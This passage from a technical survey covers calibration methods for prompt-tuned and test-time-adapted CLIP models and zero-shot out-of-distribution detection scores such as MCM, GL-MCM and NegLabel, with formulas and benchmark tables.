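*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, from February 2026, describes the problem more generally as underconfidence on trained classes combined with overconfidence on new ones. The results above suggest that this depends on the method, since CoOp showed mainly the second fault and KgCoOp mainly the first. The proposed remedy adds two terms to the training loss. The first uses the margin $m_i$, the logit of the true label minus the highest other logit, over a batch of $B$ images:

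$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\alpha\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} m_i + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(m_1, \dots, m_B)$$

The first part rewards large margins, which counters underconfidence. The second penalises uneven margins, which counters isolated spikes of confidence. On new classes a larger margin may just widen the lead of a wrong label, so a second term holds the class embeddings in shape. With $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for the mean and covariance of the tuned class embeddings, and $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ for those of the frozen CLIP,

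$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{moment}} = \lVert \mu - \mu_0 \rVert^2 + \lVert \Sigma - \Sigma_0 \rVert_F^2$$

This moment matching fixes the centre and spread of the whole set but lets individual classes move. The table shows average ECE over eleven datasets, with CoOp as the starting point. DAC sets temperatures for new classes based on the distances between class embeddings.

| Added to CoOp | ECE, trained classes | ECE, new classes |
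| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 6.35% | 12.45% |
| One fitted temperature | 2.96% | 9.45% |
| DAC | | 7.00% |
| Penalty on the logit range | 9.27% | 5.20% |
| Margin term and moment matching | 2.93% | 4.79% |

An ordinary fitted temperature does as well as the new method on the trained classes, so the method's benefit is on new classes. Most of that benefit appears to come from moment matching. In a test on ten datasets with MaPLe, which learns prompt vectors for both encoders, the reported average ECE on new classes is 5.09% with the margin term alone. But the ten individual values average 6.15%, the same as MaPLe without the term. Adding moment matching lowers the average to 4.48%.

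### Spreading out the class embeddings

Several methods for improving calibration in test-time tuning also act on the class embeddings. Yoon and colleagues found that handwritten templates with more widely spread class embeddings tended to have lower calibration error, and they built C-TPT on this finding. C-TPT adds a term to TPT's entropy loss that rewards distance between the class embeddings and their common centre. O-TPT instead pushes the class embeddings towards right angles with each other. On the texture dataset, Choi and colleagues measured a spread of 0.32 and an ECE of 21.2% for TPT, compared with a spread of 0.47 and an ECE of 7.9% for O-TPT.

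This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who blame CoOp's overconfidence on class embeddings that are too far apart. The two groups measure spread differently, one from the centre and the other from the nearest neighbours, and they study different kinds of tuning. Both findings could hold if calibration worsens whenever the spread rises above or falls below the pre-trained model's, but that is a conjecture. In any case, spread rarely limits confidence by itself, because two class embeddings with a cosine of 0.9 still allow a gap of up to 45 logits.

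### Keeping the logits in their original range

*Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (2024) traces the miscalibration to the logit range, the difference between an image's highest and lowest logit, which grows during adaptation. The overall size of the logits does not cause it, since the softmax depends only on their differences. The fixes keep the range at its zero-shot value. The penalty in the last table does this during training, and SaLS does it afterwards by rescaling each image's adapted logits until their range matches the original. Shrinking the range much further raises ECE again, since the probabilities then approach an even split.

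The range depends only on the largest and smallest logits. If the original logits are 27, 25 and 10 and the adapted ones are 27, 21 and 10, the range is 17 in both cases, so SaLS changes nothing even though confidence has risen from 88% to 99.8%. This probably explains why SaLS helps so little after test-time adaptation. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, it reduced TPT's average ECE on the ImageNet variants from 12.09% to 9.97%, while matching entropy reduced it to 5.64%.

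In the February 2026 experiments with CoOp, the training penalty also cut accuracy on the satellite-image classes used in training from 90.2% to 47.1%, presumably because it kept the prompt from learning the task.

### Temperatures without labels

Fitting an ordinary temperature requires labelled images, which test-time adaptation is meant to avoid. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (September 2026) begins by keeping TPT's predicted label but reporting the original CLIP's confidence on the same image. This alone lowered calibration error more than SaLS or C-TPT did. However, the reported confidence may belong to a different label from the predicted one, and the probabilities no longer form a consistent set.

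CoTS, the method built on this result, fits a temperature $T$ for each image. It takes the roughly six altered views on which the adapted model is most confident and searches for the $T$ that brings the adapted model's confidence on those views closest to the original CLIP's. It then divides the adapted logits of the unaltered image by that $T$. On a dataset of textures, this added 0.05 seconds to TPT's 0.19 seconds per image.

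The next table compares the families on the same ViT-B/16 with the same TPT implementation.

| Method | Accuracy, ImageNet variants | ECE, ImageNet variants | Accuracy, eleven datasets | ECE, eleven datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 57.2% | 4.98% | 64.0% | 4.33% |
| TPT | 60.7% | 11.90% | 65.2% | 11.30% |
| C-TPT | 59.3% | 6.67% | 64.6% | 5.23% |
| O-TPT | 57.5% | 4.97% | 64.1% | 4.77% |
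| SaLS | 60.7% | 10.98% | 65.2% | 9.94% |
| CoTS | 60.7% | 5.30% | 65.2% | 4.28% |

O-TPT is about as well calibrated as the original CLIP but hardly more accurate, so on average the tuning brings little benefit. C-TPT falls between TPT and O-TPT. CoTS keeps TPT's accuracy by design, and its calibration error is close to the original CLIP's. These figures can't be compared with those of Jiang and colleagues, whose version of TPT was less accurate on the same images, so it is unclear whether matching confidence or matching entropy works better.

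Combining the two kinds of adaptation also increases calibration error. When TPT started from a CoOp-trained prompt, its average ECE on the ImageNet variants rose to 19.95%. CoTS reduced this to 5.06%.

Choi and colleagues replace the entropy loss instead of correcting its effects. Their loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the average over the altered views and the prediction for the original image:

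$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{views}} \,\Vert\, p) = H(p_{\text{views}}, p) - H(p_{\text{views}})$$

The first term, the cross-entropy, pulls the original image's prediction towards the views. Subtracting the entropy of the views removes the incentive to sharpen them. Before averaging, each view gets its own temperature, between 0.1 and 10, so confident views count for more. A view with 90% confidence gets $T = 1.09$ and one with 50% gets $T = 5.05$.

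With this loss, entropy fell by 0.25 on correctly classified images and rose by 0.14 on misclassified ones. Average confidence in wrong answers on the texture dataset was 36% instead of 61%. On the ImageNet variants, accuracy was 59.6% and ECE 3.55%, compared with 60.0% and 11.99% for TPT in the same set-up and 57.2% and 5.04% for zero-shot CLIP. The loss thus kept most of TPT's accuracy gain, with a lower calibration error than the original model. Choi and colleagues tested it only on CLIP models.

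Corrections that use the original CLIP as their reference carry over its calibration errors. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, where zero-shot CLIP already has an ECE of 21.2%, TPT raised it to 31.0% and CoTS lowered it only to 17.5%. These corrections would have the same problem with the open reproductions of CLIP whose unscaled probabilities are poorly calibrated. For such a model, it makes sense to fit a temperature for the zero-shot classifier first and use the scaled probabilities as the reference for the adapted one.

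## Detecting unfamiliar images from the known class names alone

The corrections in the previous section bring CLIP's confidence closer to its accuracy on images whose class is in the label list. They don't help with an image of a wolf when the list contains only "dog" and "cat", because the softmax still divides 100% of the probability between those two labels. Rejecting the wolf requires a score that is lower for images of unlisted classes than for images of listed ones. The simplest such scores need only the class names.

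### Maximum concept matching

Ming and colleagues proposed maximum concept matching (MCM), which works as follows:

1. Put each of the $K$ class names into the template "this is a photo of a" and embed the sentences.
2. Embed the image and compute its cosine similarity $s_j$ with each sentence.
3. Divide the cosines by a temperature $\tau = 1$, apply the softmax and take the highest probability as the score.
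4. Set a threshold $\lambda$ that 95% of in-distribution (ID) images reach, and reject every image that scores below it.
5. Give each accepted image the label with the highest cosine.

$$S_{\text{MCM}} = \max_k \frac{\exp(s_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

The score needs no training and no example images, but setting the threshold requires a sample of images from the listed classes. These images don't need individual labels.

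MCM leaves out CLIP's multiplier of 100 (a $\tau$ of 0.01), so its scores are all close to $1/K$ and are not meaningful as probabilities. For the dog photograph with cosines of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.20, the MCM score is 0.3433, just above $1/K = 0.3333$.

A short calculation shows what this small excess measures. Dividing the numerator and denominator by $\exp(s_{\max}/\tau)$ gives

$$S_{\text{MCM}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j \exp\bigl(-(s_{\max}-s_j)/\tau\bigr)}$$

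The gaps between cosines are small compared with $\tau = 1$, and $e^{-x} \approx 1 - x$ for small $x$. With $\bar{s}$ for the average cosine over the list,

$$S_{\text{MCM}} \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{s_{\max} - \bar{s}}{\tau}\right)$$

In the example, the highest cosine is 0.27 and the average 0.24, so the formula gives $1.03/3 = 0.3433$, which agrees with the exact value to four digits. MCM thus measures how far the best label stands out from the average of the list. CLIP's usual confidence depends mainly on the lead over the runner-up, and the two can rank images in opposite orders:

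| Image | dog | wolf | cat | Softmax, $\tau = 0.01$ | Highest minus average | MCM, $\tau = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A wolfish dog | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 73% | 0.027 | 0.3422 |
| A bicycle | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 79% | 0.013 | 0.3378 |

The usual confidence is higher for the bicycle than for the dog, because the dog's probability is split between two similar labels. MCM scores the dog higher. A system may therefore need two temperatures, one near $T = 1.5$ for the probability it reports and a much higher one for deciding whether to accept the image.

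The soft temperature cannot help when there are only two labels, because the score then depends only on the difference between their cosines. The wolf photograph has cosines of 0.24 with "dog" and 0.19 with "cat", while a real dog has 0.27 and 0.20. Their MCM scores are 51.2% and 51.7%, and the dog would rank above the wolf at any temperature. Whether a threshold can separate the two depends on how much the scores of other dogs vary.

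Because MCM uses a softmax, adding the same amount to every cosine leaves its score unchanged. Its threshold also depends on the number of labels. A threshold of 0.011 suits 100 labels, where the lowest possible score is 0.010, but with 1,000 labels nearly every image would score below it.

### The theorem behind the softmax

Ming and colleagues prove that, under one assumption, the softmax lets through no more out-of-distribution (OOD) images than the highest cosine alone. The assumption is that an OOD image has similar cosines with all the labels. Let $\hat{y}$ be the label with the highest cosine and $s_{(2)}$ the second-highest cosine. For some $\delta > 0$, every OOD image must satisfy

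$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq \hat{y}} \bigl(s_{(2)} - s_i\bigr) < \delta$$

In words, the runner-up exceeds the average of all labels except the top one by less than $\delta$. Write $\lambda$ for the threshold on the MCM score and $\lambda_{\cos}$ for the threshold on the highest cosine. The theorem states that the softmax detector's false positive rate is no higher than the cosine detector's whenever $\tau$ exceeds

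$$\tau_{\min} = \frac{\lambda (K-1)\,(\lambda_{\cos} + \delta - s_{(2)})}{K\lambda - 1}$$

The reason takes three steps:

1. If the softmax detector accepts an image, the inequality $e^{-x} \ge 1 - x$ implies that its highest cosine exceeds the average of the others by at least $\tau(K\lambda - 1)/(\lambda(K-1))$.
2. By the assumption, that average is greater than $s_{(2)} - \delta$, so the highest cosine is greater than $s_{(2)} - \delta$ plus the amount in step 1.
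3. If $\tau > \tau_{\min}$, this sum is greater than $\lambda_{\cos}$. The cosine detector therefore accepts every OOD image that the softmax detector accepts.

Ming and colleagues checked the condition on 100 ImageNet classes, with photographs from the nature site iNaturalist as the OOD images. They read $\lambda_{\cos} \approx 0.26$, $\delta \approx 0.03$, $s_{(2)} \approx 0.23$ and $\lambda \approx 0.011$ from their plots. These values give $\tau_{\min} \approx 0.65$, below the $\tau = 1$ they use, so they call the softmax provably better in this case.

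The check is much more fragile than that wording suggests, since the denominator $K\lambda - 1$ is a small difference between two nearly equal numbers. Three thresholds that all round to 0.011 give very different bounds:

| $\lambda$ | $K\lambda - 1$ | $\tau_{\min}$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0105 | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| 0.0110 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 0.0114 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

With the value in the top row, the theorem would not cover $\tau = 1$. The check uses a single value for the second-highest cosine, which also differs from image to image. For an OOD image with $s_{(2)} = 0.18$ and the other values unchanged, the bound is 1.20.

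Raising the temperature does not solve the problem either. With $\lambda$ fixed, a higher $\tau$ pushes every score towards $1/K$, and the detector eventually rejects every image, including those from the listed classes. In practice $\lambda$ is reset for each $\tau$, and $\tau$ then nearly cancels out of the condition. The condition still requires that, for an ID image right at the threshold, the best label stand out from the others by more than $\lambda_{\cos} + \delta - s_{(2)}$, about 0.06. A threshold of 0.011 implies that it stands out by about 0.09, which is enough, but 0.0105 implies only 0.05, which is not. The theorem explains when subtracting the average should help, and the experiments provide the evidence that it does.

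### Results on long and short lists

The main test uses all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the label list. The OOD images come from iNaturalist, SUN and Places (two scene collections), and Textures (close-ups of surfaces), without the categories that overlap with ImageNet's. Ming and colleagues used CLIP-B/16 for both rows below, which give the FPR95 for each collection.

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
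| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest cosine | 61.66% | 64.39% | 63.67% | 86.61% | 69.08% | 83.59% |
| MCM | 30.91% | 37.59% | 44.69% | 57.77% | 42.74% | 90.77% |

With the same embeddings, applying the softmax reduces the average FPR95 by 26 points. MCM still accepts more than 40% of OOD images when it keeps 95% of the ImageNet images. In a separate test with 100 ImageNet classes, raising $\tau$ from 1 to 10 made little difference, as the approximation predicts, because at high temperatures the score is already almost linear in the highest cosine minus the average.

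On shorter or more specialised lists of class names, the error is often close to zero and the softmax matters less. The next table gives FPR95 averaged over the same four OOD collections.

| Label list | MCM | Highest cosine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models of car | 0.08% | 0.07% |
| Breeds of pet | 1.70% | 0.14% |
| Dishes | 1.86% | 2.37% |
| 10 ImageNet classes | 0.33% | 2.22% |
| 20 ImageNet classes | 2.60% | 13.93% |
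| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 42.74% | 69.08% |

For pets, the plain cosine does better than MCM. All the labels name cats and dogs, so a photograph of any pet probably has a fairly high average cosine with the list, while a street scene has a low one. MCM loses this information because it subtracts the average. On a mixed list, the average is less useful for judging whether an image belongs. MCM's FPR95 was 7.09% on a list of 200 bird species and 32.58% on 100 ImageNet classes, so a list's difficulty does not depend on its length alone.

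Ming and colleagues also built a harder test from ImageNet-10, which has ten classes, and ImageNet-20, which has twenty classes chosen to resemble them, as wolves resemble dogs. With ImageNet-10 as the list, MCM had an FPR95 of 5.00% and an AUROC of 98.71%. With the roles swapped, the figures were 12.91% and 98.09%. These results are good, but with so few labels, an image from a listed class rarely has a second label whose cosine is close to the highest. Results are much worse when the list is all of ImageNet and the classes outside it are similar, as a later section shows.

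In another test, the images from the listed classes showed birds against water or land, and the OOD images showed the same backgrounds without birds. MCM had an FPR95 of 5.87%, compared with 39.57% for a classifier trained on the bird images and scored by its softmax confidence. The classifier had presumably learned to associate the background with the bird.

On the full ImageNet list, the larger CLIP-L/14 model lowered MCM's average FPR95 to 38.17%, though the error on textures rose slightly. Averaging the text embeddings of five templates, such as "a blurry photo of a" and "a photo of many", lowered FPR95 further to 35.23%. These five templates did slightly better than the 80 used by Radford and colleagues.

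Ming and colleagues stress that MCM competes with detectors trained on ImageNet, and with CLIP-L/14 it beats several of them. But the best trained detector in their table, a linear classifier on CLIP-L/14's image features, did better, with an FPR95 of 29.42%. Miyai and colleagues note in their survey that the four OOD collections are semantically far from ImageNet's classes, which may make them easy to tell apart.

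### Raw cosine, energy and entropy

Detectors for conventional classifiers often use two other scores, which *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) lists beside softmax confidence as the classical choices. One is entropy, and the other is the energy score. Applied to cosines, the energy score is

$$E = \tau \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(s_j/\tau)$$

and a detector accepts images with a high $E$. Taking the logarithm of the MCM formula connects all three quantities:

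$$\tau \log S_{\text{MCM}} = s_{\max} - E$$

MCM is therefore the highest cosine minus the energy score, apart from a logarithm that doesn't change how images are ranked. At $\tau = 1$, $E$ is roughly $\log K + \bar{s}$, so it mostly reflects the average cosine. At very low temperatures, it approaches the highest cosine. $E$ doesn't measure how far one label stands out in either case.

*Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports an FPR95 of 82.21% and an AUROC of 79.57% for the energy score with zero-shot CLIP-B/16 on the ImageNet test, which is worse than the plain cosine. An AUROC of about 80% means that images from listed classes tend to have higher energy than images from unlisted ones, so subtracting the energy discards some useful evidence. MCM's better results suggest that the subtraction removes more noise than evidence,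 because images differ in how well they match texts in general.

The ranking of scores reverses for classifiers trained on labelled images. When Ming and colleagues trained a linear layer on CLIP-B/16's image features, the energy score had an FPR95 of 35.92%, compared with 59.89% for the softmax confidence. They attribute this to the training loss, which already pushes the right label's logit far above the others, so applying a softmax exaggerates the resulting overconfidence. Zero-shot CLIP's cosines differ by only a few hundredths, and the softmax magnifies differences that the highest cosine alone does not show. A user who adapts CLIP to labelled data should therefore compare the scores again.

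Entropy behaves more like MCM. At a soft temperature, expanding the logarithm gives

$$H \approx \log K - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_1, \dots, s_K)}{2\tau^2}$$

so low entropy means that the cosines vary a lot across the list. One label that stands out raises this variance, but so does a group of labels that fit the image moderately well. In the tests with the true label removed, Miller and colleagues found entropy and the highest softmax probability within a point of each other in AUROC for CLIP. That leaves little reason to prefer either.

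### Images that show several objects

MCM uses one embedding for the whole image, which mixes everything in it. Most ImageNet photographs of a stretcher also contain people, so the embedding carries less information about the stretcher, and the score falls. *GL-MCM* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) adds a score for the parts of the image.

CLIP's image encoder computes a feature for each region of the picture, on a 14 × 14 grid in ViT-B/16, and then pools the 196 features into one. GL-MCM (global-local MCM) skips the pooling, maps each region's feature into the shared space and compares it with every label:

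1. Compute the cosine $s_{i,k}$ between each region $i$ and each label $k$.
2. Apply the softmax over the labels within each region, again with $\tau = 1$.
3. Take the highest probability over all regions and labels as the local score.
4. Multiply it by a weight $w$ and add it to the MCM score of the whole image.

$$S_{\text{GL}} = S_{\text{MCM}} + w \cdot \max_{i,k} \frac{\exp(s_{i,k}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_{i,j}/\tau)}$$

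On the ImageNet test, with $w = 0.5$, average FPR95 fell from 42.74% to 35.25% and AUROC rose from 90.77% to 91.51%. The largest gain was on iNaturalist, where FPR95 fell from 30.91% to 17.42%. On textures, FPR95 fell by about 2.5 percentage points, but AUROC also dropped slightly.

The local score alone performs poorly, with an average FPR95 of 73.59%. One reason may be that it takes the maximum over 196 regions and 1,000 labels, which gives an unrelated image 196,000 chances of an accidental match. A region also covers only part of a large object.

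The method is intended for images that contain both listed and unlisted things. Miyai and colleagues built two such test sets from COCO and Pascal VOC, two collections of everyday scenes with labelled objects. Every ID image showed objects of one listed class together with objects of at least one unlisted class. On these sets, they gave the local score the same weight as the global score ($w = 1$).

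| ID images | Score | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO | MCM | 73.96% | 85.55% |
| COCO | Local score only | 65.30% | 83.74% |
| COCO | GL-MCM | 62.21% | 87.94% |
| Pascal VOC | MCM | 38.88% | 92.86% |
| Pascal VOC | Local score only | 48.72% | 88.08% |
| Pascal VOC | GL-MCM | 31.12% | 93.81% |

GL-MCM improves both averages, but an FPR95 of 62% on COCO is still too high for a detector to be very useful alone. The gain also depends on the OOD images. With the COCO list, GL-MCM had a higher FPR95 than MCM on textures (72.08% against 65.10%).

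The user decides whether a picture of a dog beside an unlisted bicycle should count as ID. Someone searching a photo archive for dogs would want it accepted, but someone collecting clean portraits of dogs would not. Higher values of the weight $w$ admit more mixed scenes. Choosing $w$ takes at least a few example images because the right value depends on what the user wants.

### The modality gap

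MCM compares images with texts, but CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space. This modality gap partly explains why a correct match has a cosine similarity of only about 0.27. Hu and colleagues argue that the gap makes class names poor reference points for detection.

Their argument compares a class's text embedding $r$ with an ideal reference point $w^*$, which one would get by training on labelled images. They first show that each ideal reference point is a weighted sum of image embeddings, rescaled to length one. It therefore lies in the span $\mathcal{S}$ of the image embeddings, meaning the set of all vectors that such sums can produce. Text embeddings may lie partly outside it. For each class, this gives

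$$\lVert r - w^* \rVert^2 \ge 2\bigl(1 - \lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{S}}(r) \rVert\bigr)$$

where $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{S}}(r)$ is the part of $r$ that lies inside the span. In terms of angles, the cosine between the text embedding and the ideal reference point cannot exceed the length of that part. If the part has length 0.6, no rewording that leaves the length unchanged can bring the cosine above 0.6.

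The theorem is correct but less relevant to detection than it appears. CLIP-B/16's embeddings have 512 entries, so the embeddings of a few thousand varied images probably span the entire space, in which case the bound is zero. If part of a text embedding does lie outside the span, that part is at right angles to all those image embeddings and adds nothing directly to their cosines with the text. It can affect the scores only by making the rest of the text embedding shorter, and the ranking of labels would change only if this shortening differed between classes.

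The simplest way to narrow the gap is to shift the two sets of embeddings towards each other. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) describes a version for classification that estimates the vector between the two groups, moves images and texts along it in opposite directions by an adjustable amount, and rescales them to length one. Before rescaling, moving all the texts by the same vector changes an image's similarity scores with all labels equally. The softmax cancels this change, so a smaller gap does not by itself make MCM better.

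Hu and colleagues instead let the reference points move individually, using the unlabelled images that the detector receives. Their version for class names alone works like this:

1. Start with the text embeddings of the class names as reference points.
2. Compute the MCM score of each arriving image from the original text embeddings.
3. If the score is above a threshold, take CLIP's probabilities for the image as provisional labels and move the reference points one small step so that their own predictions agree better with these labels. Otherwise leave them alone.
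4. Score the image by applying the MCM formula to the current reference points.

The reference points start as text embeddings and move towards the image embeddings of their classes, in steps that shrink as more images are accepted. The table compares the scores on the ImageNet test with CLIP-B/16 and gives FPR95 for each collection. The first two rows use figures from Ming and colleagues and Miyai and colleagues.

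| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCM | 30.91% | 37.59% | 44.69% | 57.77% | 42.74% | 90.77% |
| GL-MCM | 17.42% | 30.75% | 37.62% | 55.20% | 35.25% | 91.51% |
| Moving reference points | 7.45% | 27.80% | 44.17% | 42.50% | 30.48% | 92.13% |

Hu and colleagues list 43.93% for MCM, so differences of about a point between papers mean little. The moving reference points have the lowest average FPR95 of the three scores. They gain most on iNaturalist and textures and almost nothing on Places, where their AUROC is lower than MCM's.

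However, the comparison is not quite even, because MCM and GL-MCM score each image in isolation, whereas the third method learns from the test images as they arrive. The same photograph can get different scores depending on which images came before it, and an image from an unlisted class that passes the threshold in step 3 moves the reference points in the wrong direction. Hu and colleagues tested how image order affects a stronger version that also uses 10,000 extra words. Its average FPR95 was 12.79% with shuffled images, and it rose to only 13.28% when all ID images came first and 13.75% when all OOD images did. The version with class names alone might be less stable, because it has no extra words to match the OOD images.

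Reference points made from images don't always work better than class names. In earlier work, Ming and colleagues averaged the image embeddings of each ImageNet class and scored images by their Mahalanobis distance to these averages, a measure that accounts for the spread of the embeddings. The average AUROC was 73.14%, far below MCM's 90.77%. This doesn't refute Hu and colleagues, because the embeddings came from the encoder's penultimate layer, before the final mapping into the shared space, and the distance requires a large covariance matrix that is hard to estimate.

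### Intermediate layers of the image encoder

Every score so far uses the output of the image encoder's last layer, but earlier layers retain details that the last one may lose. *Mysteries of the Deep* extends MCM by choosing informative layers and combining them with the last one, without training. Early layers were weak on their own, but adding selected intermediate layers consistently improved detection across seven image encoders.

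The difficulty is choosing the layers without OOD images. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) shows how such a choice can work, using medical images:

1. Map the output of each layer into the shared space and compute its MCM score.
2. List candidate groups of layers, each including the last layer.
3. Run a set of ID images through every group and combine the scores within the group.
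4. Measure how widely these combined scores are spread, using the entropy of their histogram.
5. Keep the group with the lowest entropy, so that the ID images score as uniformly as possible.

This rule assumes that a group of layers that gives listed images similar scores will also separate them from unlisted ones. In *CLASP*, Islam, Bhandary Panambur and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on tissue images and found only a weak relation between low entropy and good detection. They also found that using more layers helped on the tissue images, while using fewer helped on chest X-rays.

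They point to a second weakness, which applies to MCM in general. Keeping only the best match in each layer discards how well the image matches the other labels, which can differ between two images with the same highest cosine in every layer. CLASP keeps the cosines of all labels in the chosen layers, adds a compressed copy of the image embeddings and fits a Gaussian to these features on unlabelled ID images. It then rejects images that lie far from that distribution.

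On tissue images from unfamiliar sources, CLASP reached an AUROC of 87.54% with UniMedCLIP, a medical CLIP-type model, much higher than the confidence scores did. With another medical model, BioMedCLIP, a detector that used only image embeddings did better than CLASP. CLASP needed 1,815 calibration images for the tissue test. Its results cannot be compared with those on ImageNet because the tests cover only medical data. Some of the OOD images also differ from the ID images in the equipment used, so the shift is partly a covariate shift.

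The best layers may even differ between images within the same task. *Not All Layers Are Equal* (2026) finds no group of layers that is best everywhere and trains a small network to pick a group for each image. Choosing per image beats fixed combinations, but the network learns from a few labelled ID images and approximate OOD examples retrieved from the web.

### Using the original CLIP as a second opinion

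Using labelled images can give a lower error on the ImageNet test than the class-name scores above. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2026) adapts CLIP-B/16 to a few labelled images per class and keeps a frozen copy of the original model. Each image and each label then has two embeddings, one from the frozen model and one from the adapted model. The method sums the four image-text cosines for each label and computes the energy score from these sums.

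The idea is that an unlisted image may score highly with the adapted model because of some accident of the training images. To keep a high total, it would also have to match the frozen embeddings, which never saw those images. The ablation shows which of the four cosines matter:

| Cosines in the sum | FPR95 | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen image, frozen text | 42.63% | 90.66% |
| Adapted image, adapted text | 45.88% | 89.70% |
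| Both of these pairs | 46.61% | 90.00% |
| Adapted pair, plus frozen image with adapted text | 21.37% | 94.60% |
| Adapted pair, plus adapted image with frozen text | 41.77% | 90.85% |
| All four | 18.53% | 95.72% |

Adding the frozen pair to the adapted pair does not improve results, so combining the adapted model with the original CLIP is not enough by itself. Nearly all of the gain comes from comparing the frozen image embedding with the adapted text. The other mixed pair, the adapted image embedding with the frozen text, contributes much less. The argument about accidental matches does not explain this difference, because it applies equally to both mixed pairs. The full method's FPR95 also varied across the three training runs, with a standard deviation of four points.

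The method in the first row needs no training, and its 42.63% is almost the same as MCM's 42.74%. This is surprising if Tamang and colleagues used the energy score for that row, for which Hu and colleagues report 82.21%. Tamang and colleagues may have used a different score or scaling, so the row is weak evidence for the energy score on zero-shot CLIP.

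## Detecting unfamiliar images with extra words for what is not in the list

The scores in the previous section compare an image only with the listed class names. If the list holds only "dog" and "cat", such a score can show at most that neither name fits a photograph of an orchid well. Adding "orchid" to the list makes the photograph much easier to reject, because CLIP can then match it to its proper name. However, it is difficult to find suitable words without knowing which images will arrive.

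### Known names, generated names and negated names

Stanislav Fort, Jie Ren and Balaji Lakshminarayanan avoided this difficulty in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). They assumed that the user knows the names of the OOD classes and added those names to the label list. In *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024), Jiang, Liu and colleagues applied the idea to ImageNet's 1,000 classes and the four OOD collections from the previous section. The average FPR95 was 14.69%, compared with 43.93% for MCM.

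That result requires CLIP's own temperature, $\tau = 0.01$, at which the few best-matching labels get nearly all the weight. At $\tau = 1$, which works well for MCM, one correct label among many barely changes the score, and the FPR95 was 64.20%.

ZOC (2022), by Sepideh Esmaeilpour and colleagues, uses a captioner, a network that describes pictures in words, to generate candidate labels for each image and adds them to the class names for that image. This can cause errors on ID images. If the captioner describes an Alaskan malamute as a "dog" and the class list contains only the breed, the extra word fits the photograph well, and the detector may reject the image.

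ZOC's captioner was trained on COCO, which covers a limited range of everyday objects. For the ImageNet test, Jiang and colleagues replaced it with the multimodal language model LLaVA and used ChatGPT to remove words too similar to the class names. The FPR95 was still 85.19%, about twice MCM's. This is weak evidence against ZOC in general, because Jiang and colleagues built this version and were proposing a competing method.

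CLIPN (2023), by Hualiang Wang and colleagues, uses additional data to train a second text encoder for prompts that deny a class, such as "not containing a dog". It compares how well the image matches the ordinary and the negated prompts. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, CLIPN had an average FPR95 of 31.10%, against 43.93% for MCM, and an AUROC of 93.10%, against 90.82%. With the smaller CLIP-B/32, CLIPN's FPR95 was 40.07%. The next section covers other methods, which train negated prompts on labelled images of the task.

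### NegLabel: thousands of words from a dictionary

NegLabel, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, needs no captioner and no training. It takes its negative labels from WordNet before any image arrives:

1. Collect WordNet's nouns and adjectives, which number in the tens of thousands.
2. Put every word and every class name into the template "The nice dog." and embed the results.
3. For each word, compute the cosines with all class names and find the value that only 5% of them exceed.
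4. Keep the 10,000 words for which this value is lowest.
5. Divide these words into 100 groups of 100.
6. For each image and each group, apply the softmax to all the class names and the group's words together, and add up the probabilities of the class names.
7. Average the 100 sums to get the image's score.

For one group, with cosines $s_i$ for the $K$ class names and $n_j$ for the $M$ negative labels, the sum in step 6 is

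$$S = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp(100\,s_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp(100\,s_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{M} \exp(100\,n_j)}$$

With 1,000 classes, step 3 uses the cosine for roughly the 50th most similar class name instead of the highest cosine, so that one unusual name cannot disqualify a word. Step 6 adds up the scores of all the real labels, so confusion among them does no harm. Jiang and colleagues show a husky in a shark costume, which CLIP classifies as a great white shark. Both are ImageNet classes, so the total stays high even though the prediction is wrong.

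Choosing the words takes a few minutes on one graphics card, and scoring adds about a millisecond per image. The method does not change the predicted class.

Suppose the real labels are "dog" and "cat" and the negative labels are "bicycle", "orchid", "bridge" and "curtain". The table below uses invented cosine similarities. The last column uses two groups of negative labels, "bicycle" with "orchid" and "bridge" with "curtain".

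| Photograph | dog | cat | bicycle | orchid | bridge | curtain | Score, one group | Score, two groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Dog beside a bicycle | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 27% | 63% |
| Orchid | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.19 | under 0.1% | 16% |
| Wolf | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 99.8% | 99.9% |

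Grouping limits false alarms because a negative label can lower the score only in its own group. The bicycle label lowers the second photograph's score by 73 points without grouping and by 37 points with two groups. With 100 groups, the reduction would be less than one point. Grouping also raises the orchid's score, but a list of 10,000 words probably contains many that suit a picture of a flower, so a real orchid photograph would score low in many groups.

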